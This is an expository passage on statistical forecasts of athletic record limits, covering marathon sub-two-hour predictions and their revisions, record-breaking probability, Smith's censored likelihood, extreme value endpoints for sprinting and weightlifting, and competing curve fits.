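The Cyclist Union had relaxed its equipment rules by then, which could explain why the forecast for the hour record failed. The Ironman result is harder to explain. According to the fit, the event had come within 0.05% of its limit in 2003, and the interval for the limit was only three minutes wide. Patrick Lange's winning time in 2018 was more than seven minutes faster than the lower end of that interval. Because the record had barely changed for years before 2008, the fit gave a falsely precise estimate of the limit. Some of the other forecasts may never be tested. The Elfstedentocht, a 200-kilometre skating race on Dutch canals, needs thick ice and had not been held since 1997.

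### From limits to plateaus

In later defences, the team relied less on fitted limits and more on the results of a wider group of athletes. Berthelot and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a world record depends on one exceptional person, so they looked at each year's ten best performers in 70 events. Those performers' marks had levelled off in most events over the previous 20 to 30 years. They thought new records by runners such as David Rudisha and Dennis Kimetto did not change this finding, because the yearly top-ten marks had not improved along with the records. They allowed that the men's 100 metres and the marathon might still have a little room for improvement.

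Yearly top tens are better evidence than records because one extraordinary performance has much less influence on them, but they show only when progress stopped, not why. The 2015 review lists several possible causes besides physiology, including stricter drug testing, money, and sports organisations having already searched most of the world's population for suitable athletes. In 1993 Chinese women produced a third of the year's best performances in athletics, a share that no country has matched since, and the team suggested that doping may explain the last burst of progress in that decade. If a sport goes from widespread doping to serious testing, its results could plateau for a generation while its clean athletes keep getting faster.

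The team also pointed to racing greyhounds, thoroughbred horses and frogs in jumping contests, whose performances have levelled off in a similar way. A plateau in several species weakens the objection that the rules of one sport are responsible, but it doesn't help to locate a limit for humans.

The 2015 review comes close to conceding the critics' point about technology. It says that every effective innovation had rapidly improved performance and every ban had reduced it, and that new equipment or rules could end the stagnation. The remaining claim is that athletes will stop improving if nothing around them changes. That is much easier to defend than the forecast for 2027, but it sets no numerical limit that a record could exceed.

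Two years later, *Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?* (Marck, Antero and colleagues, 2017) extended the plateau argument to human height and lifespan. A critic replied in Outside's *Relax, we're nowhere near end world records* that people had announced the end of records many times before. In 1981, for example, the British runner Ron Hill thought two hours and five minutes was a realistic limit for the marathon.

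## The marathon limit and its revisions

By the end of 2007 the marathon record was 34 seconds faster than the limit Ron Hill had suggested. In *A statistical timetable for the sub-2-hour marathon*, Simon Angus was more cautious and attached odds to every prediction. Angus fitted a limiting exponential, another name for the exponential approach, to the men's and women's world records since 1950. The curve gives the trend, and prediction lines below it show the times that a runner would beat with a chance of 1 in 4, 1 in 10 and so on.

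Each line crosses two hours on a different date, so the date the model gives depends on the odds chosen. Monash University's *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032* lists the dates for men.

| Odds of a time under two hours | Date |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | January 2013 |
| 1 in 50 | April 2017 |
| 1 in 20 | June 2024 |
| 1 in 10 | May 2032 |
| 1 in 4 | March 2054 |

Angus took 1 in 10 as the benchmark. At those odds the limit was 1:58:05 for men and 2:05:31 for women.

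The table is enough to reconstruct the men's curve roughly. If the scatter is normal, odds of 1 in 50 mean that the trend is 2.05 standard deviations slower than two hours, and odds of 1 in 4 mean that it is 0.67 slower. Since the trend levels off at about two hours, its distance from that limit shrinks by a factor of three between 2017 and 2054, which implies a half-life of about 23 years. The 1-in-10 limit is 115 seconds below two hours, so the standard deviation is about 90 seconds. The average error of a normal distribution is 0.8 standard deviations, so this agrees with the average error of around 70 seconds that Monash University reports.

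### A limit that fell faster than the record

Kelvin Kiptum ran 2:00:35 in Chicago in October 2023. When Angus added that time and Eliud Kipchoge's 2:01:09 from 2022 to the data, his estimated limit dropped to 1:55:40. On 26 April 2026, Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, the first official time under two hours. In Monash Lens' *Kenya’s Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*, Angus gave a new limit of 1:54:00.

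| Year of estimate | Record | Limit | Gap | Level ratio | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 2:01:39 | 1:58:05 | 214 s | 97.1% | 1 in 10 |
| 2023 | 2:00:35 | 1:55:40 | 295 s | 95.9% | 1 in 4 |
| 2026 | 1:59:30 | 1:54:00 | 330 s | 95.4% | not stated |

The record improved by 129 seconds and the limit by 245, so the gap grew even though the runners got faster.

The limits in the table aren't directly comparable, because Angus changed the odds in 2023. Monash Lens' *Marathon under two hours is closer than ever* (2023) uses the 1-in-4 line because Kiptum's run lay close to it once the fit included that run. Shorter odds give a slower limit, so the change made the fall look smaller. With a standard deviation of 90 seconds, the 1-in-4 limit in 2019 would have been about 1:59:00. At constant odds, the limit fell by about 200 seconds by 2023, rather than 145, and the gap grew from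 about 160 seconds to 295.

The size of the 2026 revision depends on which odds the new limit uses. If 1:54:00 is also a 1-in-4 limit, it is 100 seconds below the 2023 figure. But if Angus went back to 1 in 10, the right comparison is with a 2023 limit of about 1:54:50, and the fall was only about 50 seconds. (This uses a standard deviation of 80 seconds, which the odds that Angus later published for Sawe's race imply.)

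The data may have changed too. The 2019 study used records since 1950, whereas Angus says the odds for Sawe's race reflect records since 1960. Leaving out the 1950s, when the record was falling quickly, would make the trend straighter and the estimated limit lower.

Changing the odds affects the dates even more. Angus wrote in 2023 that Kiptum had brought the first sub-two-hour marathon forward by five years, to March 2027, which is the date at 1-in-4 odds. The 2019 date at the same odds was March 2054, and Kipchoge's 2022 record had moved it to November 2031. Together, the two records moved the forecast by 27 years at the same odds. The date moved so far because the 2019 trend levelled off at almost exactly two hours, where a small shift in the curve moves the crossing by decades. The change of odds is also easy to miss. For example, 220 Triathlon's *How likely was Sabastian Sawe’s world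 record at the London Marathon* (2026) gives March 2027 as the 1-in-10 date.

### Was the forecast wrong?

Sawe ran under two hours six years before May 2032, the date by which the forecast gave a 10% chance of it happening. A single early success can't refute a forecast that allowed for one. Monash University's 2019 announcement that the barrier "will likely be achieved in May 2032" wrongly implied that 2032 was the expected date, which makes Sawe's run look like a clear miss.

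Interpolating between the 2019 dates gives odds of about 1 in 17 for a sub-two-hour time in April 2026, and about 1 in 35 for a time as fast as Sawe's. How surprising this is depends on what the odds refer to. In The Conversation, Angus wrote that the chance would reach 10% "by that time", which sounds like the total chance up to 2032. If so, the model had missed something or the runners were lucky.

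The result is much less surprising under the single-race reading, which Angus gave elsewhere. With one race a year at the 2019 odds, the chance of at least one sub-two-hour time is about 30% by April 2026 and 60% by May 2032. With two such races a year, the chance is about 50% by April 2026. These figures generously assume that the races are independent and that each is fast enough to follow the record trend.

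The sequence of records suggests that the 2019 curve levelled off too early, and it is better evidence of this than Sawe's race alone. Under the fit that excludes the later records, Kipchoge's 2022 time was about a 1-in-4 performance, Kiptum's about 1 in 10, and Sawe's rarer still. All three were faster than the trend, each by more than the last. The records aren't independent, though, so they are weaker evidence than three separate tests would be.

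Angus judged the 2023 version of the forecast a success. Using data up to Kiptum's run, the model gave odds of 1 in 4.29 for a sub-two-hour time on the day of Sawe's race and 1 in 7.4 for 1:59:30. Angus called the first result "pretty likely" and wrote that Sawe was "just a touch early" compared with March 2027. The odds are a fair test because the fit did not include Sawe's time. But a date with 1-in-4 odds is not the expected date, and by the rough arithmetic above, the trend in the 2023 fit would not have reached two hours until about 2040.

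Angus himself also thought a sub-two-hour marathon was less likely than the model's estimate of nearly one in four. In *Lowering the marathon mark*, an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal, he recalled thinking that the runners would break the record but "there's no way they'll do sub-2".

Angus is more cautious about the limit itself and warns that tiny deviations in the line today can greatly shift a point far in the future. Nobody has lowered the record since London. Sawe ran only one race in 2026, according to World Athletics' *In his words* (2026). Amos Kipruto won in Chicago that October in 2:01:09, according to World Athletics' *Feysa and Kipruto triumph in swift Chicago races* (2026).

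### The women's limit

The women's fit has more serious problems. Its limit of 2:05:31 was 594 seconds, or 7.3%, faster than Paula Radcliffe's 2003 record of 2:15:25 (the study gives 8.6%). Its average error was about 200 seconds, nearly three times the men's.

Angus used the two limits to find a women's equivalent of the two-hour marathon. Two hours is 1.62% slower than the men's limit, and adding 1.62% to the women's limit gives 2:07:33. Angus rounded this up to a target of 2:10:00. According to the model, the odds of a woman running that time had already reached 1 in 10 in January 1996.

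No woman did so until 2024, when Ruth Chepngetich ran 2:09:56 in Chicago. Her later three-year ban, after a positive test for a diuretic, has cast doubt on even that time, according to 220 Triathlon. If the chance of success each year was at least 1 in 10, the probability of 28 failures in a row was at most about 5%. This is stronger evidence against the women's curve than Sawe's single race is against the men's.

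Angus's explanation is that many of the best potential runners, especially in East Africa, never get the chance to compete. Outside accepts that this is reasonable but doubts that it accounts for most of the difference. The first women's record in the data is 3:37:07, from 1963, when most marathons did not admit women. By 1975 the record was 2:38. Opening the sport to women drove much of that improvement and can't be repeated. But the exponential is fitted to those years as part of the same approach to a limit, so they affect how much further it predicts the record will fall.

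The early dates count against the model, but the limit could still turn out to be right. World Athletics' *Assefa holds on for 2:11:04 as Adola regains Berlin crown* (2026) reports Tigst Assefa's time in Berlin, which is within six minutes of the limit.

### Forecasts without a limit

Several forecasters used curves that never level off. A 2014 analysis in the statistics magazine Significance used the fastest men's time of each year since 1988, converted to speed. It left out earlier years because the population of top runners had changed so much. This made the standard errors larger but was meant to avoid a biased forecast. The analysis assumed a straight-line trend and used Smith's likelihood for records. It forecast that the year's best time would fall below two hours between 2030 and 2037, and that the world record might do so a few years earlier.

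Downey (2023), in *Another step toward a two-hour marathon*, also fitted straight lines to speed. After Kiptum's run, the line through records since 1970 predicted a two-hour marathon in 2033, plus or minus six years, and the line through records since 1998 predicted one in 2032, plus or minus five. Downey said the early end of these ranges was more likely, because the last three records were all above the long-term trend.

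A cruder calculation in Outside's 2019 review of Angus's study came closer. The men's record had fallen by 5 minutes 11 seconds since 1998, and at the same pace it would drop below two hours within six or seven years, by about 2026. The reviewer did not adopt this as a forecast, because bigger prizes and better shoes had helped lower the record and might not do so again.

Sports Performance Bulletin (2026) describes another close forecast, from a quadratic that gives the year as a function of the time:

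year = 0.045X² − 15.12X + 3194

With X = 120 minutes, the result is 2027. A version that included Kipchoge's unofficial 2017 run gave 2026.

| Forecast | Curve | Date for two hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significance | straight line in speed | 2030–2037, record somewhat earlier |
| Outside | straight line in time since 1998 | about 2026 |
| Downey, since 1970 | straight line in speed | 2033 ± 6 |
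| Downey, since 1998 | straight line in speed | 2032 ± 5 |
| Sports Performance Bulletin | quadratic | 2027 or 2026 |

The quadratic's success doesn't show where the record will end up. Setting X to zero in the same equation gives the year 3194 for a marathon time of zero. The record was only about 1% above two hours when most of these forecasters worked, and a curve can be accurate over that distance but absurd further out. For the same reason, an accurate date from an exponential would not have confirmed its limit.

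*One hundred and fifty years of sprint and distance running* used a much longer series, the season's best performances in eight Olympic running events, to forecast performances up to 2100. It fitted both an exponential curve and an experience curve, a power law in which each doubling of accumulated experience brings the same percentage improvement. Season's bests suit this purpose better than records, but they still can't show which of the two curves will hold in 2100.

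### Joyner's physiological estimate

In 1991 the physiologist Michael Joyner estimated the best possible marathon from the body's capacities instead of past results. The answer was 1:57:58, about nine minutes faster than the record at the time, as Berry and Gladden (2025), in *Skinny (lower) legs run fast marathons*, recall. *Physiological Resilience* gives the model as

marathon speed = maximal oxygen uptake × sustainable fraction × 60 / running economy

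Maximal oxygen uptake is the most oxygen a runner can use per minute for each kilogram of body weight. The sustainable fraction is the share of that uptake the runner can maintain for the whole race. Running economy is the oxygen needed to cover a kilometre, so a lower figure is better. For example, a runner with an uptake of 80 millilitres, a sustainable fraction of 85% and an economy of 190 millilitres runs at 21.5 kilometres per hour and finishes in 1:57:54. With an economy of 195 millilitres, the time is 2:01:00.

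Angus noted that the 2019 limit was only seven seconds slower than Joyner's estimate. This is weak support for either figure, because a change of 0.1% in any of Joyner's inputs moves the result by about seven seconds, and Angus's figure depended on choosing 1-in-10 odds. At 1-in-4 odds, the two would have differed by about a minute. The revisions also ended the agreement, since 1:54:00 is almost four minutes faster than Joyner's estimate.

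Joyner's figure has held up better in that it hasn't needed revising, since Sawe's record is still 92 seconds slower. But the equation has no term for fatigue, and physiologists now emphasize more how well a runner maintains their capacities late in the race, which they call resilience or durability. Grivas (2026) argues in *A physiological perspective on the first official sub 2 hour* that durability is the main scientific question raised by Sawe's run. Sawe ran the second half in 59:01, nearly a minute and a half faster than the first.

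### Carbon-plated shoes

Angus's model assumes that small innovations in training, nutrition and equipment arrive at a steady rate. Racing shoes with a stiff carbon plate and thick, light foam, which became common among elite runners after 2017, may have been too large an innovation to fit that assumption. *Speed Trends in Male Distance Running*, which covered the earlier period from 1980 to 2013, described it as unclear whether changes in shoes had had any measurable effect.

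Shoes could matter a great deal because they improve running economy. *A minimal power model for human running performance* calculated that improving economy by only about 1% would be enough to lower Kipchoge's 2:01:39 to 1:59:58. Reaching that time through endurance alone would take a 16% increase, which the paper considered unrealistic in the near future. *Influence of advanced shoe technology on the top 100 annual performances* reports that elite runners' maximal oxygen uptake is similar to values from the 1960s, so recent progress must have come mainly from other factors.

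The timing of the records fits this explanation. Downey points out that Radcliffe's record for women-only races stood from 2005 to 2017, and that runners in the new shoes then set two more in quick succession. But these are only two records, and other conditions also changed. When Kipchoge ran 2:00:25 in Monza in 2017, the official record was 2:02:57. Joyner, in *limits of maximal human performance*, lists three differences from an ordinary race: a loop course, pacemakers who sheltered Kipchoge from the wind, and the shoes. The result alone can't show how much each contributed.

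Even a modest gain from shoes could have moved Angus's limit a long way. In the series 100, 90, 84, lowering the last value by one unit moves the fitted limit from 75 to 66.7. If that unit is a permanent gain from new equipment, the true limit falls only to 74. The fit overshoots because the one-time gain makes progress appear to be slowing less. The marathon fits use many more records, so the effect on them is smaller but in the same direction. The shoes therefore probably account for some of the fall from 1:58:05 to 1:54:00.

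Future equipment could change the limit again. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, Angus told the Associated Press that a 1:54:00 marathon might be "a different kind of marathon", run under different rules on shoe materials and feedback technology.

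## Why records slow down without a limit

Records slow down even if athletes never change and their performances have no limit, because the best result so far becomes harder to beat as attempts accumulate. Berthelot and colleagues took the slowdown in world records as a sign that athletes were nearing their limits. Before attributing any of the slowdown to a limit, a forecaster needs to know how much slowing the accumulation of attempts would produce on its own.

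### The chance of a new record

Suppose athletes make n independent attempts, all from the same distribution, with no ties. The best attempt is then equally likely to be any of the n. The nth attempt sets a record only if it is the best so far, so its chance of doing so is 1/n, whatever the shape of the distribution. That chance is 1 in 10 for the tenth attempt and 1 in 100 for the hundredth.

Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of records, counting the first attempt as one:

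1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The sum is 2.93 for 10 attempts, 5.19 for 100 and 7.49 for 1,000. It grows without bound but more and more slowly, roughly as ln n + 0.58.

Glick checked the formula against Vancouver weather in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (1978). He took 65 years of rainfall for each month of the year and counted the record highs and lows in each series, reading it both forwards and backwards. The 48 counts averaged 4.77 records, and the formula gives 4.76. Such close agreement is partly luck, since reading the same data backwards adds little independent information. But the monthly hours of sunshine gave a similar average of 4.67.

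By the same argument, the record after n attempts has a probability of n/(n + m) of surviving another m, because that is the chance that the best of all n + m attempts is among the first n. So the record has an even chance of surviving another n attempts. Very long lifetimes are likely enough to make its expected lifetime infinite.

Long-standing records are weak evidence of a limit. The men's long jump record set in 1991 was the best jump in the 96 years since the first modern Olympics. Counting each year as one attempt, that record would have had a 73% chance of lasting through 2026 if long jumpers had stopped improving, whether or not a limit exists.

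Luck alone can't explain the history of sporting records, though. The 147 Olympic events in the 2008 study averaged 22 records each, and athletes of unchanging quality would need about two billion attempts to expect that many. Records also come in clusters. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) notes that runners set the men's 100 metres record in every year from 2005 to 2009. With one independent attempt a year since 1912, the chance of a record in all five of those years is less than one in ten million. The paper compared 171 record series from sport, games, biology and technology with simulated ones, and the model of independent, unchanging attempts reproduced almost none of them. One reason is that a single exceptional athlete can set many records, as Sergey Bubka did when he set 19 in the pole vault in ten years.

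### A fitted limit where none exists

An example with no limit shows how badly an exponential approach can mislead. Suppose that higher scores are better and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance of a score above x is exp(−x) and there is no highest possible score. This distribution is memoryless, so a score that beats the record does so by 1 on average, whatever the record is. The expected best score after n attempts therefore equals the expected number of records, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

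After 10, 20 and 30 attempts, the expected best is 2.929, 3.598 and 3.995. The improvements are 0.669 and 0.397, so the second is 0.594 times the first, and the three-point formula gives a limit of about 4.58. A forecaster would report that the record had reached 87% of its limit and that the remaining gap was halving every 13 attempts.

| Attempts | Expected best | Fitted exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
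| 10 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 20 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 30 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| 40 | 4.28 | 4.23 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 4.37 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 4.56 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 4.58 |

The expected best passes the fitted limit at the 55th attempt, but the errors are small until then. At 40 attempts the fitted curve is only 0.05 too low, much less than the variation between real series, so a forecaster who waited for another ten attempts would probably take the result as confirmation.

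In this example records become rarer but the improvements don't get smaller, which suggests checking the size of improvements as well as their frequency. Shrinking improvements don't prove there is a limit either, because improvements also shrink under a normal distribution, which has no upper end. When the record is 2 standard deviations above the mean, the next one beats it by 0.37 standard deviations on average. This margin shrinks slowly, to 0.28 when the record is at 3 standard deviations and 0.23 at 4. The average improvement in the Olympic events fell by more than half, which is more than a normal distribution would usually produce by itself, so real progress had probably slowed as well.

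### Growing numbers of competitors

If more people compete each year, records come more often. If the quality of athletes doesn't change, the chance that this year's best is a record equals this year's share of all attempts ever made. When attempts grow by a fixed percentage each year, that share stops falling and settles at roughly the growth rate. A sport that keeps growing by 2% a year would eventually reach a rate of about one new record every fifty years and stay there indefinitely.

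According to Berdahl and colleagues, Yang studied this model in 1975 and concluded that population growth isn't the main reason athletes broke Olympic records so quickly. The figures from the 2008 study support this. The number of competitors at the Games grew by about 3.6% a year between 1896 and 2004. If attempts had grown at that pace and athletes' quality had stopped changing in 1971, when new records began to become less frequent, each event would have produced at most 0.05 records a year by 2007, but the actual figure was 0.17.

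Part of the difference could come from athletes who broke their own records several times, or from a busier competition calendar. Even so, the difference suggests that performances were still improving in many events in 2007.

Growth in the number of attempts also changes the shape of the record curve. In the example with exponential scores, the expected best rises with the logarithm of the total number of attempts. If that total doubles every decade, the record improves in a straight line, by 0.69 per decade, even though the athletes are no better. If the number of attempts per decade stays constant, the curve flattens. The effect of growth is much smaller for normally distributed performances, where going from 1,000 attempts to 2,000 raises the expected best by about 0.2 standard deviations.

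### How many events really improved

A forecaster who has every year's best result can measure how much of the improvement goes beyond luck. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007) did this for athletics in *Evolution of Athletic Records*. They treated the yearly best in each event as a random draw from an unchanging normal distribution. They took the mean and standard deviation from a reference period, calculated the best result to expect over the following years, and compared it with what athletes achieved.

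In the men's 100 metres at the German championships, for example, each year's best time from 1973 to 1984 averaged 10.35 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The best of twelve draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations better than the mean. This predicts a best time of 10.15 seconds for 1985 to 1996, and the actual best was 10.16. The winners in this second period were no faster on average than before, so luck fully explains a time almost 0.2 seconds better than the earlier average.

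Of the 22 German events, 18 ended within two standard errors of the prediction. The other four (the discus, the 110 metres hurdles and the two walks) had better results than predicted. Former East German athletes dominated the walks just after reunification, so some of that progress came from adding competitors. Reunification had little effect on most events. Gembris and colleagues explain that adding competitors works like adding years, and a rise from about 60 million to 80 million inhabitants adds little when the expected best grows so slowly.

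World-class athletes improved in more events. Gembris and colleagues used the world's best results of the 1980s to predict the best of the 1990s in 19 events. In nine of them, including the 100 metres, the 5,000 metres and the marathon, athletes beat the upper end of the predicted range. In the discus and hammer, the best results fell just short of the range. The team concluded that athletes had truly improved in 20–50% of the world-record disciplines.

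The prediction ranges are somewhat too narrow because they ignore the error in estimating a mean and standard deviation from only ten yearly results. So luck alone might put one or two events above the range, but not nine. "True" improvement here means only that luck in a fixed population doesn't explain it. Drugs or more competitors can produce it. After the team first published its results, a letter to the editor suggested that new doping methods had caused the sudden gains in middle-distance running in the 1990s.

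### Smith's likelihood for records

When only the records are known, a forecaster can use the likelihood that the statistician Richard L. Smith published in 1988. In a year with no new record, the best time is unknown but must have been slower than the standing record. Statisticians call such an observation censored, a term survival studies also use for patients who are still alive when the study ends.

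Let f_t be the probability density of the best time in year t, and S_t(r) the probability that this time is slower than r. With r_t as the record at the end of year t, the likelihood is

L = ∏ f_t(r_t) × ∏ S_t(r_t)

The first product covers the years with a new record, and the second covers all other years. The forecaster chooses a trend for the yearly best, such as a straight line or an exponential approach to a limit, and finds the parameters that maximize L.

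We can learn a lot from the years without a record. No one broke the men's mile record from 2000 to 2025. If the chance of a new record had been 10% in each of those 26 years, the probability of such a long gap would have been 0.9²⁶, or about 6%. With a chance of 3% a year, it would have been about 45%.

Smith applied the method to the mile and the marathon. The mile data were consistent with linear improvement since 1931, even though the record fell only half as far in the two decades after 1966 as in the two before. The marathon data were harder to interpret because times improved steadily until 1965 but only slightly afterwards. A normal distribution fitted the yearly best times at least as well as the distributions from extreme value theory did.

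Short-term forecasts worked satisfactorily, but Smith had serious reservations about using fitted trends to predict ultimate limits. The marathon soon became an example of the danger. Its record improved little after 1965, which could have been mistaken for an approach to a limit, but it has fallen by more than seven minutes since 1988.

The 2014 marathon forecast in Significance used Smith's method with a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is exponential and therefore has no endpoint. The data contained ten record years out of 27. If runners had not been improving, the expected number would have been 3.9, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the improvement was clearly real. An ordinary straight-line fit with normal errors gave values below the world records. The trend from Smith's method followed the records closely, partly because the method uses only an upper bound on speed for non-record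 years.

Smith's version assumes that the yearly results are independent once the trend is removed. *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* drops that assumption and allows the mean to shift over time, using the Olympic high jump as its example. As a result, the likelihood contains high-dimensional integrals that have to be approximated by simulation.

### Endpoints from the spread of top performances

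Extreme value theory needs no trend, because its evidence is how quickly performances thin out towards the top. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which performances exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. Among performances above u, the share that exceed it by more than x is

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is a scale and ξ is the shape parameter. If ξ is negative, the share falls to zero at x = σ/(−ξ), so the distribution has a finite endpoint at u + σ/(−ξ). If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), as in the example with exponential scores, and there is no endpoint. A positive ξ means that the tail is even longer.

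The next table uses an invented lifting event with a threshold of 190 kilograms and a scale of 4 kilograms.

| Shape ξ | Share of lifts above 190 kg that also exceed 198 kg | Endpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.40 | 1.8% | 200 kg |
| −0.25 | 6.3% | 206 kg |
| −0.10 | 10.7% | 230 kg |
| 0 | 13.5% | none |

A shape of −0.10 gives an endpoint of 230 kilograms and a shape of zero gives none, but distinguishing the two means distinguishing 10.7% from 13.5%, which takes many hundreds of lifts. The endpoint formula divides by the shape, just as the formula for a fitted limit divides by the curvature, so both are useless when the divisor could be zero. Extreme value theory has the advantage that it can use thousands of performances, whereas a record series may contain only twenty.

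In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, John Einmahl and Yi He estimated the ultimate men's 100 metres record from 25,244 times run by 5,618 men between 1991 and 2023, with up to five yearly bests for each runner. They assumed that each runner has a personal distribution of times with its own endpoint, and defined the ultimate record as the fastest of those endpoints. Allowing for differences between runners reduced the variance of the estimate by about 35%.

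Einmahl and He estimated the shape parameter at about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women. The method requires choosing how many top performances to use, so they repeated the calculation with cutoffs from the fastest 3% to the fastest 7% and took the median.

| | World record | Estimated endpoint | 95% lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 9.58 s | 9.56 s | 9.49 s |
| Women | 10.49 s | 10.34 s | 10.20 s |

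The lower bound is more useful than the point estimate. Einmahl and He note that their point estimate amounts to a 50% bound, so the true endpoint is about as likely to be below 9.56 seconds as above it. Usain Bolt's record rules out anything above 9.58. The larger data set narrowed the range, but Einmahl and Smeets's 2011 estimate for men, 9.51 seconds, is still inside the new 95% bound.

Florence Griffith Joyner's 10.49 provides a small test of the women's estimate because she ran it in 1988, before the data begin. The fastest time in the sample was 10.54, but the fitted endpoint is 10.34, which is consistent with her record. An endpoint slower than 10.49 would have cast doubt on the model, the wind reading or the conditions of 1988.

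Probabilities near an endpoint are much less certain than the endpoint table suggests. In *The stochastic view used in climate sciences*, Hjort (2025) gives an example of an extreme event with an estimated probability of 3.5% for the coming year and a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 19%.

### A ceiling for weightlifters

Weightlifters choose the weight for each of three attempts, and only the heaviest success counts, so the recorded result isn't the most an athlete could have lifted. *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) therefore treats each athlete's capability on the day as unknown. Every attempt gives some evidence about it, and so does the weight the athlete chose, because athletes know roughly what they can lift. The data cover 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes between 2017 and 2026.

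The limits below are for men who weigh 110 kilograms and women who weigh 86 kilograms. Lifters raise the bar overhead in one movement in the snatch and in two in the clean and jerk.

| | Best lift since 2019 | Estimated ceiling | Chance that a ceiling exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, snatch | 200 kg | 206 kg | above 99.9% |
| Men, clean and jerk | 242 kg | 245 kg | above 99.9% |
| Women, snatch | 127 kg | 143 kg | 96% |
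| Women, clean and jerk | 161 kg | 187 kg | 94% |

The shape parameter was clearly negative for men, at −0.31 and −0.40. The women's intervals extend above zero, so their ceilings are much less certain.

Leonelli also fitted the same distribution to the best successful lifts alone, as most studies of limits do. The men's ceilings then rose to 212 and 257 kilograms, because the top results include lucky lifts that lengthen the distribution's tail. This fit treated one champion's thirty competitions as results from thirty independent athletes. When Leonelli linked each athlete's results, the probability that a men's ceiling exists fell to about 80%. Repeated performances by the same few stars therefore add much less information about the ceiling than the same number of performances by different athletes.

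Including the attempts and chosen weights restored the precision, but the model also needed a value for how much a lifter's strength varies from one attempt to the next. Competition results barely determine this variation, so Leonelli fixed its value using laboratory studies of repeated maximum lifts. Without that restriction, the best fit for the men's snatch had opening attempts 17% below the athletes' capability and no finite ceiling. Varying the value within the range that the laboratory studies allow moved the most probable ceilings by at most five kilograms.

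A lucky attempt can also exceed the ceiling, because Leonelli defines capability as the weight an athlete would lift half the time on a first attempt. In 2017, a man who weighed 94 kilograms lifted 233 kilograms in the clean and jerk, 5.2 kilograms above that year's estimated ceiling for his body weight.

### A decathlon model with no endpoint

A model can also describe extreme performances without assuming or estimating a limit. In *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance*, Nguyen, Smoliga and colleagues (2026) used data from 8,668 decathlons by 1,007 athletes to model performance in each of the ten events. Their model used the athlete's age, underlying ability and results in the preceding events, with normally distributed errors. They then simulated careers of two decathlons a year from age 19 to 30 and counted how many included a score above 9,200 points, about 80 more than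 Kevin Mayer's world record.

An athlete with Mayer's abilities passed 9,200 points in about 8% of simulated careers, compared with 6% for Ashton Eaton's abilities and 10% for Roman Šebrle's. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such a score is possible but highly unlikely. That is fair for one career, but the chance that at least one of three such athletes would pass 9,200 is about 22%, and a sport gets new contenders every few years. These figures are too high, though, because the simulations leave out injuries and fatigue.

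This model has no highest possible score, because with normally distributed errors any score is possible. A maximum would also depend on who might compete. An imaginary athlete in the top 5% of decathletes in every event had an average career best of 9,561 points, but nobody knows whether such a person will ever exist.

### What stays fixed

An endpoint applies to the conditions under which athletes produced the data. Einmahl and He say they estimate the ultimate record "under the current conditions", and that extrapolating past records does not show what is possible tomorrow, as opposed to in the distant future. Their result is therefore not a forecast of the final 100 metres record. The University of Amsterdam kept this restriction in its announcement, calling a time below 9.49 seconds highly unlikely "anytime soon".

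The 100 metres estimate is only approximately "current", because the model has no trend and pools 33 years of races. If tracks, shoes or training improved during that time, the sample mixes several distributions, and the oldest races are weak evidence of what today's sprinters could do. Using only recent races would reduce this problem but leave less data to estimate the shape of the distribution.

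The choice of period also affects the estimated limit in weightlifting. Leonelli started in 2017 because officials had redrawn the weight categories and because retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics had exposed 61 doping violations in the sport. Using all the data since 1998 raises the estimated ceiling for the women's snatch from 143 to 157 kilograms. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their decathlon model can't predict a breakthrough such as a new track surface.

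Leonelli's model allows conditions to change gradually. In the men's clean and jerk, typical capability rises by 0.36 kilograms a year, and the ceiling rises with it. The estimated ceiling for 2026 is 245 kilograms, three kilograms above the best recent lift. If the trend continued for ten years, the ceiling would rise by 3.6 kilograms, which is more than the current gap between it and the best recent lift.

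## Choosing between curves that fit equally well

Extreme value theory uses many performances. A forecaster who has only a series of best values has to choose a curve to fit to them, and there are several alternatives to the exponential. In the table, b is again the limit, and α is positive for a rising series and negative for a falling one.

| Curve | Formula | How the gap closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
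| Exponential approach | b + c·exp(−kt) | by the same fraction in each period |
| Logistic | b / (1 + α·exp(−kt)) | by a fraction proportional to the current value |
| Gompertz | b·exp(−α·exp(−kt)) | by the same fraction in each period, on a logarithmic scale |
| Power law with a limit | b + c·(t + 1)^(−p) | by the same fraction each time t + 1 doubles |
| Logarithm | a − d·ln(t + 1) | no limit; the same improvement each time t + 1 doubles |

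The logistic and Gompertz curves are closely related to the exponential. If y follows a logistic curve, 1/y approaches its limit exponentially, and if y follows a Gompertz curve, ln y does. Speed is distance divided by time, so if a runner's speed over a fixed distance follows a logistic curve, the time follows exactly an exponential approach. Both curves are S-shaped only when the series rises from well below its limit. The logistic is steepest at half the limit and the Gompertz at about 37% of it.

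The power law is a more serious alternative. Its gap to the limit shrinks by a smaller fraction each period, so a series that has almost stopped improving can still be far from it.

### Five fits to one series

The next table shows least-squares fits to the six-point series with errors: 100.3, 89.6, 84.2, 80.7, 77.9 and 77.1.

| Curve | Residual sum | Limit | Forecast for step 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
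| Exponential approach | 0.47 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Gompertz | 0.39 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Logistic | 0.34 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Power law with a limit | 0.56 | 49 | 71.4 |
| Logarithm | 3.76 | none | 67.8 |

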